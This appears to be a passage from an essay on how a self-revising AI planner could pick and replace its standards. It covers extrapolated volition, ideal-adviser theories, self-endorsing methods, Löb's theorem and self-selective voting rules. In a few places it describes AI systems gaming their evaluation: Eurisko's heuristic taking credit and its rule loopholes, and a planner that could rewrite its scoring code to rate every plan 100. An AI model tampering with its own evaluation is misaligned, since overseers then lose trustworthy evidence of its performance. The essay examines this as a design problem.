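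In a side experiment, the researchers let the program change how it chose parents, starting from random choice. It soon produced more sensible methods. Its average test score reached 0.49, compared with 0.43 when the choice stayed random and 0.53 with the researchers' own method. These differences were not statistically significant, but they suggest that designers can make another part of the process editable without ruining it.

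### Whether the standard has to stay outside

In the programs that people actually ran, the standard of success ended up outside the editable code, although in Eurisko this happened only after H59. The Gödel machine can rewrite its own utility function, but it has a similar safeguard because it never judges a rewrite by a standard that the rewrite itself supplies.

A sceptic might reply that fixing the evaluator just makes experiments easier to run. Some of the reasons for fixing parts of the hyperagents support this, especially the wish to compare runs. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) tests the objection more directly by letting the evaluators evolve too. In one experiment, a coding agent evolves together with the reviewer that grades its work, and this system outperforms a version with a fixed evaluator. In another, a program that grades mathematical proofs writes its own marking scheme.

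The researchers anchored the proof grader to human marks on olympiad solutions and measured the code reviewer against known correct answers. They also favoured reviewers of scientific papers that were equally strict with human and AI work, which is itself a chosen standard. They therefore made the evaluators editable by using other standards, outside the loop, to judge them.

A program can run without any outside standard. Eurisko kept working while H59 collected its credit. The planner could edit its scoring code to give every plan 100 out of 100, but the score would then no longer be evidence that its plans had improved. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a system can lose its reference points when evaluators and skills evolve together, and calls for standards that people can test independently of the rule being revised.

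The standard doesn't have to be permanent, and there are good reasons to replace a bad one. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes an evaluator that rewards a coding agent for finishing tasks but ignores violations of its permissions. If nobody corrects this evaluator, it may repeatedly favour unsafe changes. Eurisko exploited a similar weakness in the game Traveller, where a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. It designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. The tournament organisers later changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had found.

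*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* recommends two safeguards for replacing an evaluator safely, which are tests the system has not seen and a period in which the old and new evaluators overlap. Designers could eventually replace every standard this way, much as Neurath's sailors rebuild their ship plank by plank, as long as they never judge a revision by the standard it introduces.

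Replacing an evaluator is easier in programming than in population ethics. If two evaluators disagree about a piece of code, engineers can often run it and see whether it works. Carrying out the small plan and the large plan would not show which view of population was right.

Paper review is a closer comparison, because reviewers' priorities differ and there is no objective answer. Zhang and colleagues treated past conference decisions as the correct answers, and they warn that their system can amplify any biases in those decisions. A planner scored against living people's judgments about population would likewise learn those people's leanings.

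If a designer scored the planner only on something unrelated to population ethics, such as coding, edits that improved its coding might still change how it treats possible people, and the evaluator would not detect the change.

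## Ideal reflection, and how much depends on which kind

A designer needs a standard to score the planner on population ethics. If she trusts neither her own views nor the public's present ones, she could use the views people would hold after an idealization procedure, such as long reflection with full information. The planner would then follow those views.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach indirect normativity. It is meant for cases where we may not know what we truly want or what is in our interest. Designers specify how to find the right values and leave much of that work to the AI.

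A machine has to be able to carry out the specification. In a comment on an article by Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), Yudkowsky compares the task to programming a computer to play chess. Telling the computer to make wise moves that it won't later regret gives it nothing to compute. Engineers can start work once they define a good move as one that leads to positions that pass a fixed test for winning. "What people would want on reflection" also gives a machine nothing to compute until someone specifies which kind of reflection.

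### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal of this kind. It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is for box A, but his "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

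Yudkowsky's AI would work out humanity's volition, meaning what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Knowing more corrects mistakes like Fred's, and thinking faster lets us find better plans. The clause about the people we wish we were deals with motives we reject. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells everyone that Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Growing up together means the AI models how people influence one another, rather than what each would decide alone.

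The AI acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree. The strength and clarity of those wishes count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. Where humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open and wait.

Yudkowsky first proposed that the AI should need more agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something. This precaution would affect the thousand-year planner's choice. Creating forty billion people is a specific thing to bring about, so the rule would favour the small plan unless agreement on the large one was very strong. Later in the same paper, he has second thoughts about building in such rules at the start, because a rule requiring compromise is almost impossible to remove if people have to compromise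 on how to remove it.

### A starting procedure that can replace itself

Yudkowsky calls the first version of the program the "initial dynamic". Its main job is to work out what code humanity would want to run next. To do this, it uses a procedure for extrapolating people's wishes, which the programmers write to be good enough to answer hard questions. In a June 2004 mailing-list message, *Re: Collective Volition*, he says that extrapolated humanity might change the procedure, or might choose code that is not a "Friendly AI" (his name for an AI designed to be good for people).

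The regress of rules therefore stops at the initial dynamic. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He also accepts that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different end points, each the best by its own standard, though they might all lead to the same one. If there are several, he doesn't much mind which we reach as long as it is a nice place to live, but the choice would matter greatly to someone who thinks that forty billion missing lives are a terrible loss.

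The programmers also have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate. Yudkowsky starts with the people alive today and lets the result determine whether others, such as chimpanzees, are included in the next round. He rejects extrapolating each person separately and giving each their own wish, because nobody could then redesign the rules for how the separate wishes interact. A collective procedure can decide to give individuals control, but he sees no way to switch to a collective procedure after starting with an individual one.

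Possible people have no say in the first round either, and they count only as far as the living would come to care about them. This is less one-sided than learning from people's present behaviour, since reflection could persuade the living to accept the addition view. But a supporter of that view may believe that the forty billion matter whether or not anyone now alive can be persuaded that they do.

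Yudkowsky defends the scheme's fairness with a thought experiment. Suppose al-Qaeda programmers were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. It would be useless for him to tell them to adopt his morality, or for them to tell him to adopt theirs. He thinks the best advice each side could give the other is to distrust its present views and extrapolate everyone's, and he follows that advice himself. His reason does not depend on either side's morality, so the scheme comes close to neutrality of justification between them. However, the argument persuades only designers who already suspect that they may be wrong, and Yudkowsky himself says that handing decisions to humanity is still a decision.

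He also considers a safeguard, a "Last Judge" who would review the predicted outcome and either approve or stop it. He worries that this gives the past a veto over the future. Most Americans in 1800 would have been appalled by interracial marriage, and a judge from that time might have stopped the changes that led to its acceptance. Without a judge, however, nobody would be able to notice that the extrapolation had gone wrong.

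### What full information leaves open

In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the view that something is valuable for you because an idealized version of you would value it. His main concern is how anyone could tell that an extrapolation has gone wrong. On this view, the procedure's output makes your values what they are, so nobody can test a procedure by checking whether it gives the right answer. The problem would not arise for a robot with "maximise paperclips" written in a known part of its code. Engineers could make the robot better informed and check that the line stayed the same, but people's values are not written down in one place.

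Carlsmith asks you to imagine a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. The book contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If ideal reflection includes reading it, your ideal self is an egoist who thinks the book revealed a better way to live. If it doesn't, your ideal self may remain an altruist and regard the book as brainwashing.

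A test that excludes influences that would work whatever their content would rule out a speaker who can talk you into anything, but not the novel, which works because of its content. It would also rule out some influences that few people object to. For example, we grow attached to our home towns largely because we happened to grow up there.

Carlsmith considers picking the procedure without reference to the person's attitudes, by their actual attitudes, or by their idealized attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that doesn't depend on attitudes, because someone who knows everything has nothing left to learn about the world. It works well for simple mistakes, as when a man wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unfeeling robot.

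But Carlsmith argues that if you can't work out what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, you can't work it out from all of them either. Someone torn between the two views of population could know exactly how every life under each plan would go and still be torn.

The order of learning may also matter. Two people might read the same library and end up with different values because the first books shaped how they understood the rest. And a being that knew everything would hardly be human. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light that compute something he cannot understand. This other self tells him that making a world of happy puppies instead would be an enormous mistake. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or has become an alien.

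Designers can add requirements to narrow the result, but these bring in values of their own. Asking people to imagine the affected lives vividly could help the addition view, if it made the forty billion seem like individuals with something to lose. Borrowing standards from science, where accuracy is easier to check, would probably help it too, because scientists prefer simple theories and the addition view is very simple. Carlsmith sees no reason why simplicity should count in ethics just because it helps physicists find the truth, since on the ideal-reflection view there is no independent truth about value.

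Even comfortable conditions for reflection may affect what people conclude. In many versions of the proposal, the world is paused while people think, so nobody is ill or poor and no disaster is approaching. One reader of Carlsmith's argument suggested that people in this position might come to care more about protecting a future utopia than about relieving present injustice. If so, the pause would probably lead them to favour large-scale plans.

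### Letting people choose their own procedure

The designer could instead let each person's actual attitudes determine how to idealize them. Yudkowsky does this in part, since the AI he proposes extrapolates our wishes in the way we want it to.

One problem is that people's attitudes to reflection conflict, just as their other attitudes do. Carlsmith compares trying to settle such a conflict by idealizing to telling a group divided over voting methods to "vote on it using the best procedure". Someone forced to choose a method of reflection would choose something, but the choice might depend on the weather or what they had for breakfast, so it would be a stretch to call it their plan for working out their values.

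People can also be wrong about how they ought to reflect. If a person's present preferences fix the procedure, nothing can count against those preferences. Yet someone who learns that their favourite method would make them give up a cherished value may reasonably start to doubt the method. Others might choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and kept them ignorant for good. (The approach also gives preferences about procedures authority over all the person's other preferences, which needs a defence of its own.)

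Carlsmith's third option, idealizing these people more so that they choose better, is circular because someone has to say how to idealize them before they choose. Requiring a procedure that people would favour after going through it rules out little, since even brainwashing might leave its victims in favour of brainwashing.

### Advisers who disagree

Philosophers have long discussed similar difficulties in ideal-adviser theories, on which your good is what a fully informed version of you would advise you to pursue. Connie Rosati argued against these theories in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) sets out two objections. The first is that you may not care what your adviser wants. For example, your adviser needs empathy to understand how your bluntness hurts your friends, but if you have no empathy, you may not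 care about the advice it leads to.

Rosati's second objection is that no such adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness changes what sort of person you are, unlike choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, which leaves your tastes unchanged. An adviser able to appreciate both lives fully would have to be so changeable that it had no character left from which to prefer one. Norlin replies that she shows such an adviser to be puzzling but not impossible. He adds that her arguments apply only to full information, and that she might accept a standard based on everything a person is capable of knowing. That standard doesn't require a galaxy-sized brain, but it could give two people with different capacities different answers about population from the same facts.

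David Sobel raised further objections in 1994, which Muehlhauser and Williamson apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. A person's outlook changes over time, so there is a different ideal adviser for each moment of their life, and these advisers may disagree. If an adviser must live a life to judge it, the adviser might have to live many lives in turn, losing its memory after each and recovering all the memories at the end. This could distort its judgment or drive it mad.

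Sobel also thought that an adviser used to perfection might consider an ordinary person better off dead, much as we might think the same of ourselves after severe brain damage. This could reverse the planner's decision. If such advisers rated every life 65 points lower, the newcomers' lives would fall from 60 to −5. The small plan would then total 150 billion and the large plan −70 billion, so the small plan would be better even on the addition view.

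Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, argues that even one person at one moment has many ideal selves. His example is Greenie, who wants health, good relationships and stimulating work, but most of all wants to protect the environment. With full information and flawless reasoning, she might become a marine biologist, a banker who invests in green technology or a violent eco-terrorist, and each would be a coherent development of who she is now. The terrorist would horrify the biologist and despise her comfortable life.

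Horne argues that simplicity or elegance can't break the tie between a person's ideal selves. If these qualities are part of what makes a self ideal, all the ideal selves already have them. If not, they are outside values, which a theory that bases a person's good on her own attitudes can't use. He also rejects choosing the ideal self closest to the actual one. Closeness could depend on how many of her values are preserved, how strong they are or how long she has held them. Her starting point may also be mistaken, which was the reason for idealizing.

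The ideal selves could vote. Both Horne and Muehlhauser and Williamson consider this, with the latter imagining a parliament of simulated selves who also trade with one another. Suppose a hundred ideal selves rank the small plan, the large plan and the compromise with ten billion newcomers:

- 45 prefer the large plan, then the compromise, then the small plan.
- 40 prefer the small plan, then the compromise, then the large plan.
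- 15 prefer the compromise, then the small plan, then the large plan.

If each self casts one vote, the large plan wins with 45. If the plan with the fewest votes is dropped and its supporters switch to their second choice, the small plan wins by 55 to 45. Under the Borda count, which here gives two points for a first place and one for a second, the compromise wins with 115 points to 95 for the small plan and 90 for the large. The selves hold the same opinions each time, so whoever chooses the voting rule determines which plan wins.

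Horne thinks the technical problems of voting can be solved, but worries that the result may have little to do with what the actual person cares about. His solution is to let the actual person choose which ideal self to follow. Carlsmith similarly treats ideal selves as advisers whom one is free to ignore. This approach works better for an individual deciding how to live than for the planner, whose choice affects everyone. If actual people followed different advisers, someone would still have to choose among those advisers.

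### Convergence, and what people stand to lose

The choice of procedure may still not matter in practice, because the procedures might converge. People might end up with much the same values whatever order they read the books in and whatever rules their simulated parliaments use. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. Convergence would make it much easier to defend the planner's choice to people who favoured a different procedure, but it would not prove the result correct, since everyone might converge on egoism if every route to full information included the egoist novel.

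Partial agreement could also be enough for many decisions. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and people who can't agree on a voting rule can still agree to reject one that makes everybody lose. A planner could safely reject a plan that lowered the original ten billion people from 80 to 10 and added nobody, since it is worse on both views of population. But the two views conflict on the small plan and the large one, which is why the designer wanted an idealization procedure.

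Muehlhauser and Williamson defend Yudkowsky's proposal by lowering the standard it has to meet. They treat extrapolation as a way for an AI to find out roughly what people value, not as a definition of value, which would have to give the right answer in every case. On their view, extrapolation can be useful even if it is imprecise and other methods work equally well. This seems right for cases like Fred's diamond, where a rough method can still do better than Fred's guess. Their defense helps less with population ethics, where people who disagree about the answer will also disagree about whether a procedure has brought them closer to it.

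Someone might still argue that betting on convergence is rational. If the procedures converge, people who stick to their present convictions miss the answer, and if they don't, no outcome is better than any other, so people lose nothing by deferring to reflection. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral anti-realism (the view that there are no objective moral truths), answered this argument in a comment to Carlsmith. He thinks the bet makes sense for people whose values are still unformed, but that people with firm convictions can lose by it, because they may give up something worth fighting for in exchange for the fairly arbitrary result of one procedure.

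In symbols, let *p* be the probability of convergence, *G* what a person gains by deferring if the procedures converge, and *L* what they lose by deferring if they don't. Deferring is worthwhile only if

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*

The argument for the bet assumes that *L* is zero. With *p* = 0.3, *G* = 10 and *L* = 5, the expected gain is 3 and the expected loss is 3.5, so the person should keep their convictions. A defender of the bet might object that Gloor measures both quantities by the person's present values. But a defender who says that only the values produced by reflection count already assumes that the procedure has the authority the bet was meant to justify.

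Gloor suggests that people with firm views could use conservative procedures, which fill in the details of their values without putting the central ones at risk. Carlsmith agrees that confidence is a reason for such caution, and adds that people who are very unsure of their values might want it too. Committed believers in the person-affecting view and in the addition view would therefore each ask the planner for reflection that is unlikely to change their minds. If the planner grants both requests, they will probably still disagree at the end. If it puts everyone through the same open-ended procedure, it exposes their convictions to a risk they would have refused.

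## Procedures that endorse themselves

Suppose the designer has a shortlist of procedures for reflection and no neutral way to pick one. She could apply each procedure to the choice itself and see which one it selects. A procedure that selected itself would seem to need no further rule above it, because the rule used to choose would also be the rule chosen. This is the circular option among the three ways a chain of reasons can go, and circular reasoning is usually considered a flaw. Several philosophers have nevertheless argued that this kind of circularity is unavoidable, or even that it is enough.

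### Why a method should recommend itself

In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), the philosopher David Lewis asked how to choose an inductive method, a systematic way of letting evidence determine how strongly to believe things. You want an accurate method, but you need an inductive method to estimate how accurate each one is. Lewis compared this to consumer magazines ranking one another, so that a reader needs a trustworthy magazine before she can learn which magazines to trust.

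He calls a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. Let *E_C*(*D*) be the accuracy that method *C* leads you to expect of method *D*. Then *C* is immodest if

*E_C*(*C*) ≥ *E_C*(*D*) for every rival *D*

If you trust a method that fails this condition, you should expect some rival to be more accurate and switch to it. If the rival fails too, you should switch again. Only an immodest method can keep your trust, so Lewis treats immodesty as necessary for a good method, though not sufficient. His counterexample is a fortune-teller who looked into her crystal ball to find out whether crystal gazing was reliable and saw the answer "Yes".

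The condition would still settle the choice if only one method met it. Lewis tested this on a family of methods due to Rudolf Carnap. If a sample of *s* things contains *s_i* of kind *i*, and there are *k* kinds in all, these methods put the probability that the next thing is of kind *i* at

(*s_i* + *λ*/*k*) / (*s* + *λ*)

The number *λ* measures how cautious a method is. After three red marbles and one white, a method with *λ* = 0 gives red a probability of 3/4, and one with *λ* = 2 gives it 2/3. Lewis measured accuracy by squared error and derived that exactly one value of *λ* is immodest for any given sample. When everything in the sample is of one kind, that value is 0, so someone who had seen a single red marble would have to be certain that the next was red. Lewis found this unreasonable and blamed the measure of accuracy, not the demand for immodesty.

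The uniqueness result fails once the estimate of accuracy is corrected to leave out circumstances that the evidence has already ruled out. With that correction, every one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any evidence.

### Elga's argument for dogmatism

Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, makes the stronger claim that a fundamental method contradicts itself unless it endorses itself. He discusses the conciliatory view that you should move at least a little towards the opinion of anyone whose judgment you respect. Some respected philosophers reject this view, so a conciliatory person who meets one of them must partly give it up.

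Elga thinks this is incoherent, and he adapts Lewis's magazine example to explain why. Suppose *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow *Smart Shopper*, which recommends buying only toaster Y. No reader can do both. An inductive method can have the same fault. Method M might prescribe one state of belief for anyone who sees lightning and then a rainbow, but also require its users to switch to method N as soon as they see lightning. If N prescribes a different state of belief for the same sequence, M's instructions conflict. Becoming unsure whether to use M or N doesn't reliably solve the problem, because the uncertainty also changes how one responds to later evidence.

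He concludes that any fundamental rule, meaning one whose application no other rule governs or evaluates, "must be dogmatic with respect to its own correctness". An exception for disagreement about disagreement therefore isn't special pleading. Similarly, if *Consumer Reports* ranked itself first among consumer magazines every year, it would only be staying consistent with its advice on products such as toasters.

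A self-revising planner can be as dogmatic as Elga requires without locking anything in. The thousand-year planner could follow public votes for its first century and a panel of philosophers afterwards. Its complete rule would give one instruction for each year, so its instructions would never conflict, and it could replace every working part on schedule. It could also regard its rule as the best available and still let its owners rewrite it, just as a magazine can rank itself first without trying to close its competitors.

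A procedure can also avoid recommending a rival without endorsing itself. Someone could keep making concessions to respected critics while suspending judgment on whether the conciliatory view is correct. This is odd, but people often follow rules they have no theory about.

Several views of disagreement also satisfy Elga's requirement. A stubborn person never changes their mind in response to disagreement, so disagreement about stubbornness gives them no reason to abandon the policy. On the "right-reasons" view, you should believe whatever your original evidence supported, so if it supported the right-reasons view, you should still hold that view after meeting a critic. Elga prefers a partly conciliatory view, which recommends moving toward the other person's opinion on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. All three views can apply to themselves without contradiction, but they give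 different advice on other subjects.

### Reasons that survive reflection

Lewis and Elga treat self-endorsement as something a good method must have. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives it a larger role. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. On her view, a desire that survives this reflection gives them a reason, and having a reason consists in that reflective endorsement, not in some further fact that the endorsement indicates. Nothing further then needs justifying, so the regress stops.

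Not everything passes Korsgaard's test. She draws on David Hume, who thought that our moral feelings grow stronger when we reflect on where they come from, while the understanding, left to itself, undermines its own conclusions. But the political philosopher G. A. Cohen replied in the same book that the test is too permissive. His example is a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and still endorses it on reflection. Korsgaard grants that the code gives him obligations of a sort, but argues that further reflection would lead him to value humanity as such and give up the code. Her answer therefore depends on where further reflection leads, and a designer who doubted that different kinds of reflection converge would also doubt that the Mafioso would reach that conclusion.

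Yudkowsky defends a different kind of loop in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008). He argues for trusting Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, because it has worked before. But that is a reason only for someone who already expects the future to resemble the past. He accepts the loop because he can only reason with the mind he has. Even if he let a computer program decide instead, he would still be the one deciding to trust it.

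Yudkowsky distinguishes this from ordinary circular logic with the example of a sheet of paper bearing two sentences, one saying that everything on the paper is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The first sentence implies that both are true, but nothing explains how the mass of helium could have affected what somebody wrote there. Human reasoning does have such an explanation, since natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at prediction. He concedes that most possible minds could come to agree with themselves and still be wrong, but he thinks we have some reason to believe we are not among them, because we evolved and were not generated at random.

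His distinction works well for beliefs about helium but helps the designer much less with population ethics. Natural selection favored brains that could find food and avoid predators, but it could not favor brains for being right about whether forty billion extra people should exist. Unless moral truths can somehow affect what people believe, the planner's preference for simple principles, or for judgments about cases, is closer to the sheet of paper than to a brain that evolved to predict the weather.

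### Each probability recommends itself

A circle that only one procedure could complete would be valuable even without a causal story, because it would at least settle the choice. A standard way of scoring forecasts shows why self-endorsement usually doesn't do this. The Brier score penalises a forecaster by the squared distance between the forecast and what happens, counting 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If you believe the event has probability *p* and you report *q*, the penalty you expect is

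*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The last term is zero when you report what you believe and positive otherwise. If you believe 0.7, you expect a penalty of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.46 from reporting 0.2. If you believe 0.2, you expect a penalty of 0.16 from reporting 0.2 and 0.41 from reporting 0.7. Whatever probability you believe, from 0 to 1, you expect the lowest penalty from reporting it.

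This calculation does not require anyone to observe the event. One planner could give the addition view a probability of 0.7 and another could give it 0.2, and each could calculate that its own figure was the best one to hold, although no experiment will ever produce a score for either.

A different scoring rule would change which beliefs pass. If the penalty is the plain distance between forecast and outcome, someone who believes 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 from reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 from reporting 1. Under this rule, only beliefs of 0, 0.5 and 1 pass. The Brier score is the better measure because it doesn't reward people for exaggerating, but that judgment about scoring rules has to come from outside the test. Lewis made a similar judgment when he kept the demand for immodesty and proposed replacing his measure of accuracy.

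### Counterinduction and other cheap successes

Even a rule that almost everyone considers absurd can endorse itself. Yudkowsky imagines minds that think an event less likely the more often it has happened. When you ask why they keep using a rule that never seems to work, they answer, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

The arithmetic bears them out. A common rule for learning from experience, Laplace's law of succession, puts the chance that something will work next time at

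(past successes + 1) / (past trials + 2)

If predictions made with Laplace's rule have worked 98 times out of 98, the rule assigns a 99% chance that the next one will work. A counterinductive mind counts past failures where Laplace counts past successes. If its predictions have failed 98 times out of 98, it also assigns a 99% chance that the next one will work, so it needs a record of failure to trust its own rule. If its predictions somehow succeeded 98 times in a row, it would assign only a 1% chance to another success and would have grounds to abandon the rule.

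Procedures that change values can endorse themselves even more easily. Suppose procedure A leads the planner to the addition view and procedure B leads it to the person-affecting view. The planner can then endorse whichever procedure it went through without making a mistake in comparing the results. After A, it judges the results by total welfare, finds that the large plan comes out ahead, and concludes that A was right. After B, it considers only the people who will exist anyway, finds that they do better under the small plan, and concludes that B was right.

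Carlsmith concludes that self-ratification can't identify the right way of idealizing a person because it is too easy to achieve, and even brainwashing can pass. He also worries that such an easy standard would have little connection with what you care about now.

### When self-trust is out of reach

It might seem, then, that any competent procedure could endorse itself. Mathematical logic contains a striking exception. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, applies to formal systems strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. Write □*P* for "there is a proof of *P* in this system". The theorem states that

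if the system proves □*P* → *P*, then it proves *P*

The formula □*P* → *P* means that if the system proves *P*, then *P* is true. The system can prove this formula only when it can also prove *P*. For example, a system that could prove "if there is a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" could also prove that 0 = 1, and would be inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for self-modifying machines in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They call an agent "tiling" if it approves of building successors much like itself, which approve of similar successors in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose the planner acts only after proving that an action is good, and is considering whether to hand over to a faster copy that reasons from the same axioms. It can prove that the copy will act only when there is a proof that the action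 is good. But to approve the copy without checking each of its future decisions, the planner must infer from the existence of such a proof that the action is good, and Löb's theorem blocks that inference.

The planner could approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could approve only something weaker still, so each generation could prove less than the one before. This is a problem for a machine that has to last a thousand years. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved.

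Löb's theorem suggests that self-endorsement is a poor guide to quality. Even if the planner's axioms are all true, it cannot prove in general that a copy of itself would reason correctly. An inconsistent system can prove anything, including its own reliability.

Self-trust becomes easier if a system can settle for probabilities. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues describe an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day. They treat each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited loss.

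Anything that meets this condition develops a good deal of trust in itself. Its beliefs about its own current probabilities become accurate. If its axioms are consistent, then on day *n* it becomes almost certain that no proof of up to, say, 2ⁿ symbols leads from them to a contradiction. It also comes to trust its later opinions. Roughly,

*P*_today(*φ*, given that *P*_later(*φ*) > *p*) ≥ *p*

If a logical inductor learned that its future self would give *φ* a probability above 0.9, it would already give *φ* a probability of about 0.9 or more. This doesn't contradict Löb's theorem, because the inductor never proves that it is right.

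The guarantees hold only in the long run, and the algorithm Garrabrant and his colleagues describe is far too slow to use. It also forms beliefs without choosing actions, so the planner can't use it alone to decide which successor to build. A designer who wants neutrality faces a further problem, because many different algorithms are logical inductors. They eventually agree about everything their shared axioms prove or refute, but they may disagree forever about statements the axioms leave open, and each trusts its own future opinion.

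### Voting rules that choose themselves

A group can also apply its procedure to itself, by voting on how to vote. The hundred ideal selves who disagreed about the planner's choice got the large plan from a simple vote (one vote each), the small plan from elimination (dropping the least popular plan and recounting), and the compromise from the Borda count. Suppose they now vote on which of these three rules to use, and care only about the resulting plan. They will rank the rules exactly as they rank the plans. The simple vote then selects the simple vote with 45 votes, elimination selects elimination by 55 to 45, and the Borda count selects the Borda count with 115 points.

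All three rules endorse themselves when all three are on the ballot. But if the selves choose only between the simple vote and the Borda count, 55 of them prefer the Borda count's compromise to the simple vote's large plan, so the simple vote rejects itself. Elimination also rejects itself when the only alternative is the Borda count, losing 60 to 40.

The Borda count selects itself here, but not in every case. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* (2025) gives an example with five voters and four options. Three voters rank the options x, y, z, w, and the other two rank them y, z, w, x. With four points for first place, down to one for last, the Borda count chooses y by 17 points to 14 for x, while a simple vote chooses x. Three of the five voters prefer x to y, so if the group uses the Borda count to choose between the two rules, the simple vote wins.

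Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved how general this problem is. His theorem covers rules that take voters' strict rankings of any finite set of options and pick one winner. It uses four conditions:

- Neutral: the names of the options make no difference. If every voter swaps two options in their ranking, the result swaps them too.
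- Unanimous: if all the voters put the same option first, it wins.
- Universally self-selective: take any preferences over the options, and any finite list of neutral rules that includes this one. If voters rank the rules by the options those rules would choose, the rule selects itself. (Voters are indifferent between rules that choose the same option, and the rule passes if it selects itself under at least one way of breaking such ties.)
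- Dictatorial: the same voter's first choice always wins.

Koray proved that a neutral and unanimous rule is universally self-selective if and only if it is dictatorial. A dictatorship is self-selective because no other rule can give the dictator anything better than his first choice. Majority voting fails, for example, when three voters rank three options x, y, z; y, z, x; and z, x, y. If a rule picks x, two of the three voters prefer z, so a rival rule that picks z would beat it in a majority vote. A rule that picks y or z would lose in the same way. Koray's proof shows that a self-selective rule produces a way of ranking options that meets the conditions of Arrow's theorem, which only dictatorships can meet when there are at least three options.

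Countries usually vote on one replacement at a time. New Zealand voted in 1993 to replace its first-past-the-post system, with 53.6% in favour, and the United Kingdom voted in 2011 to keep the same system, with 67.9% in favour. *Binary Self-Selective Voting Rules* proves that Koray's conclusion still holds when a rule has to survive only such two-way contests. But the paper finds an exception when voters' preferences always produce one option that would beat every other in a straight majority vote. The rule that picks this option is then the only one that is unanimous, neutral, blind to who the voters are, and self-selective.

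Another way out is to reduce the number of rival rules, as *Self-selective social choice functions* does by adding a constitution that excludes inefficient ones before the group chooses. This restriction seems modest, but somebody has to write the constitution, and the group doesn't vote on it. Koray also assumes that voters judge a rule only by its results. People who value majority rule because it is fair might keep it even when another rule would give them the outcome they want.

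### Rules that survive their own vote

Barbera and Jackson (2000), in *Choosing How to Choose*, require less of a voting rule than Koray does. In their model, a group votes on whether to make a change, and a rule is the number of votes needed to make it. The current rule remains unless enough people vote to replace it. A rule that requires *s* votes is self-stable if there is no other rule that *s* or more voters prefer to it.

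Suppose five voters' ideal numbers are 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and each voter likes a number less the further it is from their ideal. The table compares each rule with its most popular challenger.

| Rule in force | Challenger | Voters who prefer the challenger | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | replaced |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | stays |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | stays |

Under majority rule, the group votes to require four votes for any later change. Rules requiring four or five votes are both stable, but for different reasons. The four-vote rule lasts because most of the group is content with it or would like a higher number. The five-vote rule lasts only because a single voter can block a change, since the other four would rather require four votes. The starting rule can therefore matter a great deal. If any one person could change the rule at the start, the voter who likes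 the five-vote rule could impose it alone, and the other four could never undo it.

Sometimes no voting rule is stable. In Barbera and Jackson's main model, voters don't yet know how they will vote on future changes, and each prefers the rule most likely to put them on the winning side. In one of their examples, three of five voters each have a 1/2 chance of supporting a change, one has a 3/8 chance and one has a 3/16 chance. The first three want a change to require two votes, the fourth wants three and the fifth wants four. If the rule requires three votes, the first three voters lower it to two. Two votes are then enough to change the rule, so the other two voters raise it back to three. All five would move away from a requirement of one or five votes, and four of them would lower a requirement of four votes to three.

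Groups can avoid this by using a separate rule for amendments. Barbera and Jackson define a constitution as a pair (*s*, *S*), where ordinary decisions require *s* votes and changing *s* requires *S* votes. They prove that in their model every society has a self-stable constitution, such as majority rule for ordinary business with unanimity for amendments. If amendments are too easy, the constitution is likely to be unstable. California used to require a two-thirds vote for school bonds but let voters change that requirement by a simple majority, and in 2000 they lowered it to 55% with 53.4% of the vote.

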